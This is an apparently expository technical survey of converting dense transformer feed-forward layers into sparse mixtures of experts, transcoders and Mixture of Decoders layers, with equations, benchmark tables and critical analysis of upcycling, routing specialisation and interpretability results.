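Cao, Wang and Aletras (2026), in *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains*, upcycled Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B, trained them on legal and biomedical tasks, and compared how far and in what direction two experts' weights had moved. The cosine similarity between the two changes was 0.37 in Llama and 0.31 in Qwen. Unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions would have a similarity close to zero, so the copies had moved partly in the same direction.

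When the experts started with some random weights, their similarity was about 0.01 or less. This doesn't prove that they specialised, because once their neurons no longer correspond, two experts can learn the same function with different neurons and still score near zero.

### Adding noise or replacing neurons

The simplest remedy is to add random noise to some of each copy's weights:

Wᵢ = W + (1 − Mᵢ) ⊙ εᵢ

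Here W is one of the dense layer's weight matrices, Wᵢ is expert i's version, and ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry. Mᵢ contains a 1 for each weight to leave alone and a 0 for each weight to disturb, and εᵢ contains random numbers with a mean of zero.

Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025), in *Drop-Upcycling*, compared this with a more drastic method. For each expert separately, they choose a random fraction r of the neurons and replace all their weights:

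Wᵢ = Iᵢ ⊙ Rᵢ + (1 − Iᵢ) ⊙ W

Iᵢ marks the weights of the chosen neurons. Rᵢ contains random numbers with the same mean and standard deviation as the weights they replace. The method replaces a neuron's reading and writing vectors together, because if it replaced only the reading vectors, the old writing vectors would contribute to the output on the wrong inputs.

This conversion doesn't preserve the original function, so the model needs further training to recover. If r is one half and two experts run with gates of 1/2 each, then on average a quarter of the original neurons survive in both experts and contribute at full strength, half survive in one expert and contribute at half strength, and a quarter are missing. The surviving part of the output therefore averages half of FFN(x), or (1 − r)FFN(x) in general, and the random neurons add an unrelated vector to it.

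Even so, replacing half the neurons gave the best results after long training. Nakamura and colleagues built models with eight experts per layer from dense models of 152 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and trained each on 500 billion tokens. The table shows average scores on 12 Japanese and English tasks.

| Starting point | 152M base | 1.5B base |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model, for reference | 13.3 | 32.5 |
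| Random weights throughout | 16.6 | 34.5 |
| Exact copies | 17.9 | 37.4 |
| Copies with noise on half the weights | 18.6 | 39.1 |
| Copies with half the neurons replaced | 19.7 | 40.3 |
| All expert neurons replaced | 18.9 | 38.9 |

The last row is the most surprising, because these models kept the dense model's attention layers and word representations but none of its feed-forward weights, and still beat the exact copies at both sizes. Over 500 billion tokens, the harm from having identical experts apparently outweighed the benefit of inheriting the feed-forward weights.

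The best value of r, the fraction of neurons replaced, depends on how long training lasts. In shorter runs, replacing 10% or 25% of the neurons worked well at first, but replacing 50% overtook both within 150 billion tokens. A small r and a short run both leave more of the dense model intact, so they are better for keeping its original behaviour.

### Training experts on different subjects

Branch-Train-MiX, a method from 2024, separates the experts by giving them different data. It trains several copies of the whole dense model, each on its own subject, and then combines them:

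Wᵢ = the feed-forward weights of the i-th trained copy

The combined model uses the average of the copies' other weights, such as those in attention, and is then trained further with a router. In Nakamura and colleagues' version, three copies each trained on 100 billion tokens, one on Japanese, one on English and one on code. These three models and the original supplied two experts each. The combined model was ahead of plain copying at first but then improved at about the same pace, possibly because each expert still had an exact duplicate. It finished at 38.6 with the 1.5-billion-parameter base.

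In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) present BAR, a method that safeguards the original dense model by keeping its feed-forward layers as a frozen "anchor" expert. They started with a 7-billion-parameter chat model and trained separate experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, each alongside its own copy of the anchor. They then put the four new experts and the anchor into one model, averaged the shared layers that had changed, and trained only the router.

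BAR averaged 49.1 over seven categories of tests, compared with 46.7 for Branch-Train-MiX and 31.3 for the initial model. BAR's knowledge score stayed at the initial model's level, while Branch-Train-MiX's fell by almost five points. But BAR's chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7. Freezing the anchor expert keeps its weights unchanged but doesn't preserve the model's behaviour, because the attention layers have changed and the other experts add their outputs to the anchor's.

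The experts are modular in that developers can replace them one at a time. Swapping in a better code expert and retraining the router raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category changed by more than two points. However, the main results come from running all five experts on every token. With only one running, the mathematics score was 12.2, about half the initial model's 23.6, so either the mathematics expert can't do the job alone, or the router doesn't select it reliably, or both.

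Cao and colleagues preserve more of the original by freezing everything except the router and one expert at a time. The dense layer remains as a general expert, and the legal and biomedical experts start as exact copies. Before the main training, they teach the router to tell the subjects apart, using 256 examples of each. Its loss is

−log p₀(x) for general text, and −log(1 − p_irr(x)) for specialised text

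where p₀ is the probability that the router gives to the general expert, and p_irr is the total it gives to experts for the wrong subjects. A legal example can therefore use the legal expert, the general expert or both.

The experts started out identical, but with this method the similarity between their weight changes fell below 0.01. Llama's average on ten general benchmarks rose from 67.8 to 68.8. With plain copying and no frozen weights, it fell to 52.8. Ordinary fine-tuning of the dense model lowered it to 51.6, so the fine-tuning probably caused most of the drop, not the conversion.

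### Small corrections from the original weights

In *SPRI*, Shan, Mao and colleagues (2026) try to make the experts differ without disturbing the model. Each converted layer has a shared expert, which is an exact copy of the dense layer, and eight routed experts, two of which run on each token. The routed experts copy the dense layer's reading weights but start with tiny writing weights, so the new layer begins as the dense layer plus a small correction.

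The corrections come from a singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into a sum of simple pieces, ordered from largest to smallest. For the dense layer's writing matrix W, this is

W = Σⱼ sⱼ uⱼ vⱼᵀ

Each piece responds to one pattern of neuron activations, vⱼ, and writes in one direction, uⱼ, with strength sⱼ. The patterns are at right angles to each other, and so are the writing directions. Shan and colleagues cut the list of pieces into four consecutive blocks and assign each block to two experts. If R_g is the sum of the pieces in block g, an expert in that group starts with the writing matrix

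Wᵢ = α_g R_g + εᵢ, where α_g = ρ‖W‖ / ‖R_g‖

The bars denote a matrix's overall size, so α_g scales every correction to ρ times W's size. Shan and colleagues set ρ to 0.001. The small random matrix εᵢ makes the two experts in a group slightly different.

They tested SPRI on translating English speech into text in 15 languages, starting with a speech model whose language component has about 600 million parameters. The table gives the KL divergence from the original dense model's outputs, the diversity of the experts, and the BLEU score after training, which measures translation quality by overlap with human translations. Diversity is one minus the average cosine similarity between the experts' initial writing weights.

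| Method | KL divergence from the dense model | Expert diversity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned dense model | 0 | – | 19.66 |
| Plain copying | 1.64 | 0.01% | 17.19 |
| Copying with noise | 1.64 | 2% | 18.36 |
| Drop-Upcycling | 4.93 | 99.99% | 18.85 |
| SPRI | 0.12 | 88.02% | 22.24 |

SPRI seems to produce diverse experts while keeping outputs close to the original model's, but the comparison is not entirely clear. The dense model's KL of zero suggests that the KL figures were measured before training, since fine-tuning would have changed its outputs. If so, plain copying should also score zero, as long as the gates sum to one.

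The likely explanation is the shared expert. Shan and colleagues gave every method a shared copy of the dense layer, in addition to routed experts whose gates sum to one. With plain copies, the layer therefore outputs

FFN(x) + Σᵢ gᵢ FFN(x) = 2 FFN(x)

They describe no rescaling to correct the doubling, which would affect every fourth layer of the language component and could account for the whole KL divergence of 1.64. Copying with noise gives the same divergence, which fits this explanation. SPRI avoids the problem because its routed experts add almost nothing at first. The explanation is an inference from the published equations, but it makes the 1.64 poor evidence against copying itself.

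SPRI's 88% diversity figure follows from how Shan and colleagues built the experts. Eight experts form 28 pairs. SPRI puts both experts in the same group in four of these pairs, and the writing matrices in the other 24 have almost exactly zero similarity because their pieces are at right angles. This alone gives a diversity of 24/28, or 86%, and the added noise accounts for the rest. The figure measures the diversity of corrections a thousandth the size of the original weights, not differences in what the experts do.

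Drop-Upcycling should give a diversity of about 75% when r is one half, because any two experts would still share a quarter of the original neurons. A diversity of 99.99% suggests that Shan and colleagues' version replaced nearly all the writing weights or used much larger random ones. Either change would help explain the high KL divergence and would depart from the setting Nakamura and colleagues recommend.

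A fairer test kept the rest of SPRI's procedure and changed only the routed experts' initial writing weights. Copying then scored 19.64, level with the fine-tuned dense model, so SPRI's advantage over copying shrank from 5.1 points to 2.6. The remaining gain could come from the decomposition or from starting with small writing weights. A comparison with random writing weights of the same size would help separate these explanations.

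### Masks over frozen weights

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *MASKerade*, avoid copying altogether. They freeze the dense layer's weights and define each expert by the connections it keeps:

Wᵢ = W ⊙ Mᵢ

Here every entry of the mask Mᵢ is 0 or 1. In the main version, each expert keeps two of every four neighbouring weights. Two of the four experts run on each token, so the layer does about as much arithmetic as the original.

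To learn the masks, the method gives each connection a score and keeps the two highest-scoring connections in each group of four. It calculates gradients as if this selection were smooth, as Bamba and colleagues do when training their router. Each score starts as the size of the connection's weight plus a little noise that differs between experts.

A model's behaviour can change a lot even when its original weights stay the same. Zhang, Bai and colleagues trained masks for a Qwen3-1.7B model connected to an image encoder, using a mixture of visual tasks and leaving the pretrained weights unchanged. The model's score on GQA, a test of questions about images, rose from 26.0 to 62.0, compared with 58.4 for a fine-tuned dense version.

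The experts also overlap heavily. Any two share 59% of the connections that at least one of them uses, compared with about a third for random masks. More than half of each expert's connections appear in all four experts, and Zhang, Bai and colleagues call this common core a latent shared expert. It may reflect the starting scores, since all four masks initially favour the same large weights.

The choice of expert matters only moderately. Replacing the trained router with a random one lowered the GQA score from 62.0 to 59.3. When the router was random from the start and only the masks were trained, the score was 60.0. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on sending each token to a particular expert.

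### What the routing patterns show

If experts specialise by subject, the router should send different kinds of text to different experts. Nakamura and colleagues tested this with Japanese text, English text and computer code in their models built from the 1.5-billion-parameter base.

The plain copies didn't specialise. With a penalty on uneven routing summed over the whole model, the router sent nearly everything to two experts and left most of the others almost unused. With a separate penalty for each layer, it spread every kind of text almost evenly across the experts in all layers but the last. During training on 40 billion tokens, the two versions had similar losses and test scores. Using all eight copies was apparently little better than using two, as one would expect if the copies had stayed nearly interchangeable.

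Some experts received mostly Japanese, mostly English or mostly code, both in the models with half their neurons replaced and in those trained from scratch, whichever penalty Nakamura and colleagues used.

In *Router Upcycling*, Ran, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also found nearly even routing after plain copying. They trained an upcycled model with eight experts per layer on 100 billion tokens. For code, the experts' average gate values in the last layer ranged from 0.109 to 0.135, compared with 0.125 for a perfectly even split.

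They then kept the identical experts but changed the router. Instead of random weights, it starts with weights from the dense model's attention layers. It makes several projections of each token's vector and compares them with a vector Kᵢ for each expert:

scoreᵢ = Σⱼ (Aⱼx)·Kᵢ / √d′

Each Aⱼ is a projection matrix, and d′ is the length of the projected vectors. For mathematics, the gates now ranged from 0.05 to 0.28, but the similarity between the experts' outputs fell by only about 4% in the last two layers. Routing can be very uneven while the experts' outputs remain much alike, so uneven routing alone overstates how specialised the experts are.

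Cao and colleagues measured how often the experts running on a text included the one for its subject. For plain copies, the figure was 63% to 70% after training, which is about what chance would give, since two of the three experts run on each token. With their own method, it was 90% to 98% for legal and biomedical text. The comparison favours their method, however, because plain upcycling does not assign subjects to particular experts.

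Muennighoff and colleagues had earlier found little specialisation by subject in Mixtral-8x7B, unlike in their own OLMoE, which they had trained from random weights. They guessed that Mixtral's developers had upcycled it from a dense model. Nakamura and colleagues' experiment makes this plausible, because they found a similar contrast between models that differed only in their starting weights. But Mixtral's upcycling has been reported but not documented. Mixtral also has eight large experts per layer while OLMoE has 64 small ones, and this difference alone could affect how much the experts specialise.

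### Whether the specialisation was already there

The experts' division of labour in an upcycled model could come from the dense model or from the training that followed. The model that Nakamura and colleagues trained from scratch had no dense original, but its experts still divided up Japanese, English and code. A mixture of experts can therefore develop this pattern during its own training, so finding it in an upcycled model doesn't show that the dense model had separate parts for these subjects.

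In Branch-Train-MiX, BAR, and the method of Cao and colleagues, the researchers choose what each expert specialises in. For example, they create a legal expert by training one expert on legal text. The dense model may have handled law with neurons it also used for many other things.

SPRI takes the differences between experts from the dense weights, so it more plausibly uses existing structure. But singular value decomposition orders the components by size, and there is no particular reason to expect a block of similar-sized components to have its own function. Each routed expert also keeps every neuron's reading weights, so the method doesn't sort neurons into groups.

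*MASKerade* comes closest to uncovering parts of the original, since every connection in its experts was already in the dense model. But removing connections can create new functions. Suppose a neuron fires when x₁ − x₂ is positive. Without its connection to x₂, it fires whenever x₁ is positive, including on inputs where x₂ would have prevented it from firing. Zhang, Bai and colleagues also trained the masks to improve at new tasks, which rewards such changes when they help with those tasks.

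A better test would train the masks to reproduce the dense model's own outputs and repeat the conversion from different random starts. If the dense model has natural parts, the runs should find similar ones. If each run divides the connections differently, the boundaries between experts probably come from the conversion.

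## Replacing one layer with a sparse layer trained to imitate it

Distillation, the third route, trains a new student instead of reusing the dense layer's weights. The simplest version replaces one feed-forward layer and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

### Training the student

1. Freeze the dense model and run it on a large amount of text.
2. For every token, record the vector x that enters the chosen feed-forward layer and the vector FFN(x) that leaves it.
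3. Train the student f to output FFN(x) when given x.
4. Put the student in place of the original layer and measure how much worse the whole model predicts text.

In step 3, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, minimise the average over tokens of

‖FFN(x) − f(x)‖² / ‖FFN(x)‖

The numerator is the squared distance between the two outputs. Dividing by the length of the original output reduces the influence of tokens with very large outputs, but they still count for more than other tokens because only the numerator is squared.

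This loss treats errors in every direction alike, but later layers may depend heavily on some directions and hardly at all on others. Step 4 therefore separately compares the model's next-token loss before and after the replacement. Next-token loss is lower when the model gives more probability to the word that actually comes next.

The student only has to match the layer on inputs that the model produces. In *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, Boix-Adsera (2025) found that mixture-of-experts layers approximate dense layers well on real activations but not on random Gaussian inputs. This is encouraging for conversion, but it also means that a student could imitate the layer poorly on text unlike its training data.

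### Transcoders

A transcoder, the kind of wide, sparsely active layer that Ye and colleagues tested, has the same form as a feed-forward layer with ReLU. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write it as

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z holds the units' activations. Each unit has a reading vector eᵢ, which is a row of W_enc, and a writing vector dᵢ, which is a column of W_dec. The training loss is

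‖FFN(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term penalises imitation error and the second penalises unit activity. With λ at zero, the transcoder can use any number of units without penalty. As λ rises, fewer units are active and the imitation usually gets worse. An error figure is therefore of little use for judging a method without the number of active units, and fair comparisons plot one against the other.

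Transcoders grew out of sparse autoencoders, which describe what the model represents at one point but not how a layer computes its output. Because a transcoder goes from the layer's input to its output, it can stand in for the computation. Dunefsky and colleagues use this to calculate how much unit i in one layer contributes directly to unit j in a later one:

zᵢ(x) · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The first factor depends on the input, while the second depends only on the weights and so describes the connection for all inputs. With an ordinary dense layer in between, the strength of the connection would change with every input, because it would depend on which neurons were active.

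The same method works with the vectors that represent individual tokens. For one unit in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the tokens that best matched its reading vector were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Dunefsky and colleagues inferred from the weights alone that the unit probably responds to European surnames, mostly Polish ones.

They also examined 50 random transcoder units and 50 random autoencoder features from Pythia-410M without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder units and 38 of the autoencoder features. With samples this small, the two are about equally interpretable.

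### Skip transcoders

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a direct linear path from input to output:

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the others to zero, so the number of active units is fixed and the loss needs no sparsity penalty. W₂ and W_skip start at zero and b₂ starts at the layer's average output, so before training the student outputs that average for every token.

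Paulo and colleagues trained these layers on 8 billion tokens for the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia. The skip connection improved the approximation without lowering the interpretability scores. According to *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), plain transcoders sometimes reconstruct worse than sparse autoencoders, and the skip connection fixes this.

However, the interpretability scores apply only to the sparse units. The skip connection, W_skip, is a dense matrix that acts on every token, and Paulo and colleagues left its analysis to future work. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) uses a skip transcoder with K = 32 for one Pythia layer and automatically generates explanations for the sparse units, but it also leaves the skip connection unanalysed. Part of the gain in accuracy therefore comes from moving some of the computation into W_skip,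 which nobody has yet tried to explain.

### Why few active units limit the output

Apart from a constant, a transcoder's output is a weighted sum of the writing vectors of its K active units, so it lies in the space those vectors span, which has at most K dimensions. With K at 32 in GPT-2, that is at most 32 of the model's 768 dimensions.

This limit matters for groups of similar tokens. Across all the tokens that activate the same 32 units, the transcoder's outputs can vary in only 32 dimensions, while the dense layer's outputs might vary in many more. Having more units to choose from helps, but requires more weights and divides the tokens into ever smaller groups. The limit needn't be a problem for a single token, because the correct output is only one vector, which one unit could produce if it wrote in exactly the right direction.

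A skip connection loosens the limit because W_skip x can point in any direction. But W_skip is the same for every token, so only K dimensions are left to represent whatever a single linear map can't.

### How a Mixture of Decoders works

Oldfield and colleagues keep the hidden layer dense and make the choice of output maps sparse. Their Mixture of Decoders first computes two things from the input:

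z = φ(Eᵀx)
a = TopK(Gᵀx)

The vector z contains the hidden activations. It has as many entries as the original layer has neurons, and φ is the original activation function, so most entries are nonzero in a model with GELU. The vector a contains a gate for each of N experts, and only K gates are nonzero. The output is

y = Σₙ aₙ Wₙᵀz

Each expert n is a matrix Wₙ that maps the whole hidden vector to an output. This matrix serves as the second half of a feed-forward layer, also called the decoder. All the experts share the first half.

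Giving each expert its own full matrix would be far too expensive. For GPT-2, with 3,072 hidden units, a width of 768 and 21,490 experts, the matrices would contain about 51 billion weights, for one layer of a 124-million-parameter model. Oldfield and colleagues therefore build every expert from one shared matrix D and a short vector cₙ:

Wₙ = D diag(cₙ)

Here diag(cₙ) is a square matrix with the numbers in cₙ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying D by it rescales each column of D by the corresponding number in cₙ. An expert's own weights are just the 768 numbers in cₙ.

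The rank of a matrix is the number of dimensions that its outputs can fill. Oldfield and colleagues prove that the experts have the same rank as D as long as cₙ contains no zeros. In that case diag(cₙ) is invertible, because dividing each column by the same number undoes the rescaling. Multiplying by an invertible matrix can't reduce the rank, so

rank(Wₙ) = rank(D diag(cₙ)) = rank(D)

Even one active expert can therefore write in all 768 dimensions if D has full rank. In the trained models with 32 active experts, the average rank of the first 2,000 experts was 99% of the maximum.

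The factorisation also makes the layer much cheaper to compute. With ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry, expert n's output is cₙ ⊙ (Dᵀz). The vector Dᵀz is the same for every expert, so it can come out of the sum:

y = Σₙ aₙ (cₙ ⊙ Dᵀz) = (Σₙ aₙcₙ) ⊙ (Dᵀz) = (Cᵀa) ⊙ (Dᵀz)

The rows of C are the vectors cₙ. Suppose an output has two numbers, Dᵀz is (3, −2), and two experts are active with gates 0.5 and 2 and vectors (2, 0.5) and (1, 3). Computing the experts separately gives 0.5·(6, −1) + 2·(3, −6) = (9, −12.5). Combining their vectors first gives (3, 6.25), and multiplying this entry by entry with (3, −2) gives the same result, so the layer doesn't have to construct the matrices Wₙ.

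For models with SwiGLU layers, the only change is to compute z with the two reading vectors that each SwiGLU neuron has.

### Counting the weights

The GPT-2 version has four matrices:

| Matrix | Size | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| E, from the input to the hidden units | 768 × 3,072 | 2,359,296 |
| D, from the hidden units to the output | 3,072 × 768 | 2,359,296 |
| G, from the input to the gates | 768 × 21,490 | 16,504,320 |
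| C, the experts' own vectors | 21,490 × 768 | 16,504,320 |
| Total | | 37,727,232 |

Oldfield and colleagues chose the number of experts so that their layer would have as many weights as a transcoder with 24,576 units, which has 37.7 million. The dense layer that both replace has only 4.7 million. For Llama-3.2-3B, one replacement layer has 604 million weights, about a fifth as many as the entire model.

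The replacement is also slower than the original, even though few experts are active. Computing the gates requires multiplying x by all of G, which alone takes 3.5 times as many multiplications as the whole dense layer. A transcoder has the same problem, since it must compute every unit's activation to find the K largest. On a test layer, the Mixture of Decoders took 1.46 milliseconds and the transcoder took 1.39. People who want a faster model would do better with splitting.

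### A dense layer inside the sparse one

In the formula (Cᵀa) ⊙ (Dᵀz), the second factor, Dᵀφ(Eᵀx), is a complete dense feed-forward layer with the same shape as the original. The experts only rescale its 768 outputs.

If Cᵀa were a vector of ones on every token, training could bring the error to zero by copying the original weights into E and D, and the experts would do nothing useful. A transcoder cannot do this, because TopK switches off nearly all its hidden units. A low reconstruction error is therefore weaker evidence of a successful decomposition for a Mixture of Decoders than for a transcoder.

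Some of Oldfield and colleagues' findings suggest that the dense part accounts for much of the accuracy. The trained layers developed a shared expert that performs a common base transformation. In Llama, using the original SwiGLU form for the hidden layer made the error almost ten times smaller than using a plain GELU or ReLU layer. Experts with low-rank matrices, which also acted on a dense hidden vector, did worse than full-rank ones but still far better than transcoders, so full rank can't be the main reason for the advantage.

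On the other hand, Oldfield and colleagues report that the experts stayed diverse and didn't collapse into copies of the base decoder. The researchers could also train the layers without a shared expert, with only a small loss in performance. So the experts do contribute something, but the reconstruction error doesn't show how much.

### How closely the students match

Oldfield and colleagues trained students for GPT-2, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-3B on 480 million tokens of web text. They report a total of 108 sparse layers. This total seems to include the baselines, since three methods at five values of K for one layer in each model give 60, and three methods at four values of K for a second layer in each model give 48. If so, they imitated only eight dense layers.

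Replacing a layer with a Mixture of Decoders raised next-token loss less than replacing it with a transcoder or a skip transcoder, in all four models and at every value of K, the number of active units. The gap was largest at small K, because the transcoders got clearly worse as K fell while the Mixture of Decoders got only slightly worse. At the smallest values of K, the Mixture of Decoders had a reconstruction error up to ten times smaller than a transcoder's.

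Each result comes from a single, short training run. Paulo and colleagues trained their transcoders on about 17 times as many tokens, so longer training might narrow the gap.

The difference was smaller in another test, on the much larger Gemma2-27B. Oldfield and colleagues trained students with 32 active units to imitate one of its layers. They used smaller batches to fit the model into memory and stopped before training was complete. The table shows the normalised reconstruction error.

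| Student | After 10,000 steps | After 30,000 steps | After 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.147 | 0.128 | 0.119 |
| Skip transcoder | 0.128 | 0.102 | 0.093 |
| Mixture of Decoders | 0.098 | 0.093 | 0.069 |

At the end, the Mixture of Decoders had an error 42% below the transcoder's and 26% below the skip transcoder's.

Oldfield and colleagues also compared the text the models wrote. They gave each model the first four words of 512 web texts, let it generate 16 more tokens, and counted how often the model with a replaced layer produced exactly the same continuation as the original. This test is demanding because one different word can change all the text after it. The Mixture of Decoders again matched the original best.

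The paper prints the first eight continuations for two of the models. For Pythia-410M, the version with a Mixture of Decoders matched the original in seven of the eight, the one with a transcoder in three and the one with a skip transcoder in one. For GPT-2, the counts were four, zero and one, in the same order. In one example, the original GPT-2 correctly labelled the Virginia governor Terry McAuliffe a Democrat, while the transcoder version labelled him a Republican. Eight examples are too few for a precise comparison, but they show how much the output can change when only one of GPT-2's 12 feed-forward layers is replaced.

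### Probing and steering

Oldfield and colleagues tested whether the experts correspond to recognisable concepts, using 34 classification tasks. Twenty-four involved identifying a property of a whole text, such as its news topic, language or sentiment. The other ten involved identifying facts about people named in the text, such as their occupation or whether they were alive. For each task, they looked for the single expert or unit whose activity best predicted the answer.

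The experts were competitive with transcoder units but not better. On news topics, both did better than sparse autoencoder features. On the ten tasks about people, the experts did slightly worse on average.

Oldfield and colleagues also used steering to test whether the units affect what the model writes. They strengthened the first 100 units of each student, one at a time, and had the model continue the phrase "Let's talk about" ten times for each unit. They then used two other language models to judge whether the ten texts shared a theme and whether they were fluent. The Mixture of Decoders and the transcoders showed a similar trade-off between theme and fluency.

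These results support the claim that researchers can get a closer imitation without losing interpretability, as far as these tests measure it, but not the claim that the experts are easier to understand than transcoder units.

The reported results also compare the method only with other trained students and autoencoders, although Arora and colleagues argue that any new method of this kind should be compared with the model's original neurons. On a similar probing test, Ye and colleagues had found the original neurons almost level with a transcoder, and an untrained network not far behind. A method could therefore match a transcoder on such a test while improving little on the original neurons.

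### What a label on an expert leaves out

If someone labels an expert "sports news" because it is active on sports news, the label describes when the expert runs but not what it adds to the output, because that depends on all 3,072 hidden activations.

The second part is simple for a transcoder unit, which always writes the same vector dᵢ at varying strength. An expert writes cₙ ⊙ Dᵀz, which can point in a different direction on every token. If cₙ is (2, 0.5), for example, the expert adds a multiple of (6, −1) when Dᵀz is (3, −2), and a multiple of (−2, 2) when Dᵀz is (−1, 4). Both tokens could come from sports news. E and D determine how the outputs differ, and their hidden units are as dense as the original layer's neurons and may be just as hard to interpret.

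Experts lack the transcoder's fixed connections for the same reason. Dunefsky and colleagues could calculate the connection between two transcoder units from the weights because dᵢ is the same for every input. The corresponding product for an expert contains z, so it changes with the input.

Oldfield and colleagues give two reasons for putting accuracy first. First, a student that imitates the layer badly may miss important details of the original's behaviour, in which case its readable units don't accurately describe the original. Second, a student that imitates the layer well can permanently replace it, so people could inspect or steer the experts while the model runs, without also running the original layer. Chrysos makes the same case in the talk abstract *Beyond Neuron-Level Sparsity*, arguing that neuron-level sparsity forces a severe trade-off with accuracy.

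The first reason is a good argument against inaccurate transcoders, but it doesn't show that we understand an accurate student. Oldfield and colleagues say only that a close match is some evidence that the experts together emulate the original. Because the student contains a dense layer, the match could also come from a computation as opaque as the one it replaced.

A better argument for linear maps as units of explanation comes from how transcoders represent addition, which Anthropic's interpretability team discusses in the Transformer Circuits Thread. Transcoders break addition into something like a lookup table, with separate units for different combinations of numbers. But other research suggests that models arrange numbers in a geometric structure, so that a simple transformation can do the arithmetic. The lookup table is accurate in a sense, but it misses this structure. It is also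 so inefficient that capturing all of a model's computation this way would probably take an astronomical number of units.

The team's alternative is a sparse mixture of linear transforms, which uses the same basic idea as a Mixture of Decoders. If one transformation handles every case of addition, describing it could be much simpler than describing thousands of table entries. This supports using larger units only where someone can explain the transformation. An expert in a Mixture of Decoders is harder to explain because it transforms a hidden vector that is already a nonlinear function of the input.

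### Replacing more than one layer

These results come from replacing one layer at a time, and they don't guarantee that replacing every feed-forward layer in a model would work. As of 2026, the Mixture of Decoders doesn't appear to have a published successor that does this.

Errors can accumulate when several layers are replaced. If each of 12 sparse layers raised the next-token loss by 0.02 and the increases added up, the total increase would be 0.24, or 27% higher perplexity. The true total could be higher or lower, because errors in different layers can reinforce or cancel each other.

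Each student also trained on inputs that the intact dense model produced. Once imitations replace the earlier layers, later students receive slightly different inputs from those they trained on. Boix-Adsera's result with Gaussian data is an extreme case of this mismatch and suggests that a sparse imitation may depend heavily on the right kind of input. Training each student on the outputs of the students before it would reduce the mismatch but slow training.

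The students' size is another obstacle, since replacing all 12 layers of GPT-2 would take about 450 million weights, more than three times as many as the whole original model has. Training an entire sparse model at once avoids layer-by-layer errors, but that model may organise its computation differently from the dense one.

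## Training a weight-sparse model alongside a dense one

Researchers can also train a complete sparse model alongside an existing dense one and connect the two at every stage of the computation. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2025 with the weight-sparse transformers they had developed for Python code. Most of their experiments used sparse models alone, and they describe the work on connected pairs as preliminary.

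### Keeping only the largest weights

Weight-sparse training adds one operation to each ordinary training step: after updating a weight matrix, the algorithm keeps the entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. The model starts dense, and the share of nonzero weights falls gradually over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

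The method also limits activations, usually by keeping only the largest quarter of the values at several points in each layer. Every neuron keeps at least four nonzero weights, which makes it less likely to stop activating permanently.

Gao and colleagues prune a model to find the part that performs a task. Each node is a number computed inside the model, such as a neuron's activation or one entry of the vector that a layer reads. A mask either keeps a node or fixes it at its average value. They keep the model's weights fixed and train the mask to reduce a combination of the task loss and the number of nodes kept. The remaining nodes and the connections between them are the circuit.

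The 16-fold reduction in circuit size, relative to dense models with the same pretraining loss, was measured on 20 small tasks written for the study. For example, the circuit that closes a string with the right quotation mark uses two neurons and one attention head. The first neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark, and the second is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. The attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the prediction. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between these components and the rest of the network.

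### How bridges connect the two models

A sparse model trained on its own may solve a task differently from a dense model. A bridge is a learned translation between the two models' activations, meant to make their computations correspond.

Suppose each model has L sublayers, counting every attention layer and every feed-forward layer as one. Let dᵢ and sᵢ be the vectors that enter sublayer i of the dense and sparse models, respectively. The bridge there has an encoder fᵢ, which maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and a decoder gᵢ, which does the reverse. The two models can have different widths.

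The sparse model trains on the usual next-token loss plus three bridge losses. One of these makes the activations match:

Σᵢ [NMSE(fᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ) + NMSE(gᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ)]

NMSE is the squared error divided by a measure of the target's size, so a model can't lower it just by shrinking its activations. Both terms are necessary. If the sparse vector were the same on every input, an encoder could match it perfectly without using the dense vector, but no decoder could recover the dense vector from it. Without the encoder term, the sparse vector could contain information that the dense vector lacks.

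Because some activation errors matter more to later layers than others, the other two losses compare predictions. For each point i, Gao and colleagues run the dense model up to that point, encode its activations and let the sparse model finish. They also do the opposite, starting in the sparse model and finishing in the dense one:

Dense to sparse: Σᵢ KL(y, Sᵢ(fᵢ(dᵢ)))
Sparse to dense: Σᵢ KL(y, Dᵢ(gᵢ(sᵢ)))

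Here y is the dense model's own prediction, and Sᵢ and Dᵢ are the parts of the sparse and dense models from sublayer i onward. Both losses are zero only if each of these mixed runs gives the same probabilities as the dense model.

### Why one switch is an approximation

Ideally, any mixture of the two models would work. Each of the L sublayers could come from either model, which gives 2ᴸ combinations. A four-layer transformer has eight sublayers, so it has 256 combinations. Only 14 switch models exactly once, since there are seven places to switch and two directions. Gao and colleagues train on runs with a single switch and call this a first-order approximation of training on all the combinations.

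The missing combinations include some of the most informative ones. For example, running the dense model with only sublayer 3 replaced by the sparse model's version would test whether the two versions do the same job. Neither KL loss includes this run, because it has to cross into the sparse model and back. The activation-matching loss covers it indirectly. If the vectors match before and after sublayer 3, the two versions turn corresponding inputs into corresponding outputs. But the match is never exact, and errors could build up in runs that cross several bridges.

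None of the losses depends on how a sublayer computes its output. Two feed-forward layers can compute the same function with different neurons, and bridges between them would still work perfectly. Bridges therefore don't guarantee that the neurons inside the sparse layers have counterparts in the dense ones, although they are a stronger constraint than matching final predictions.

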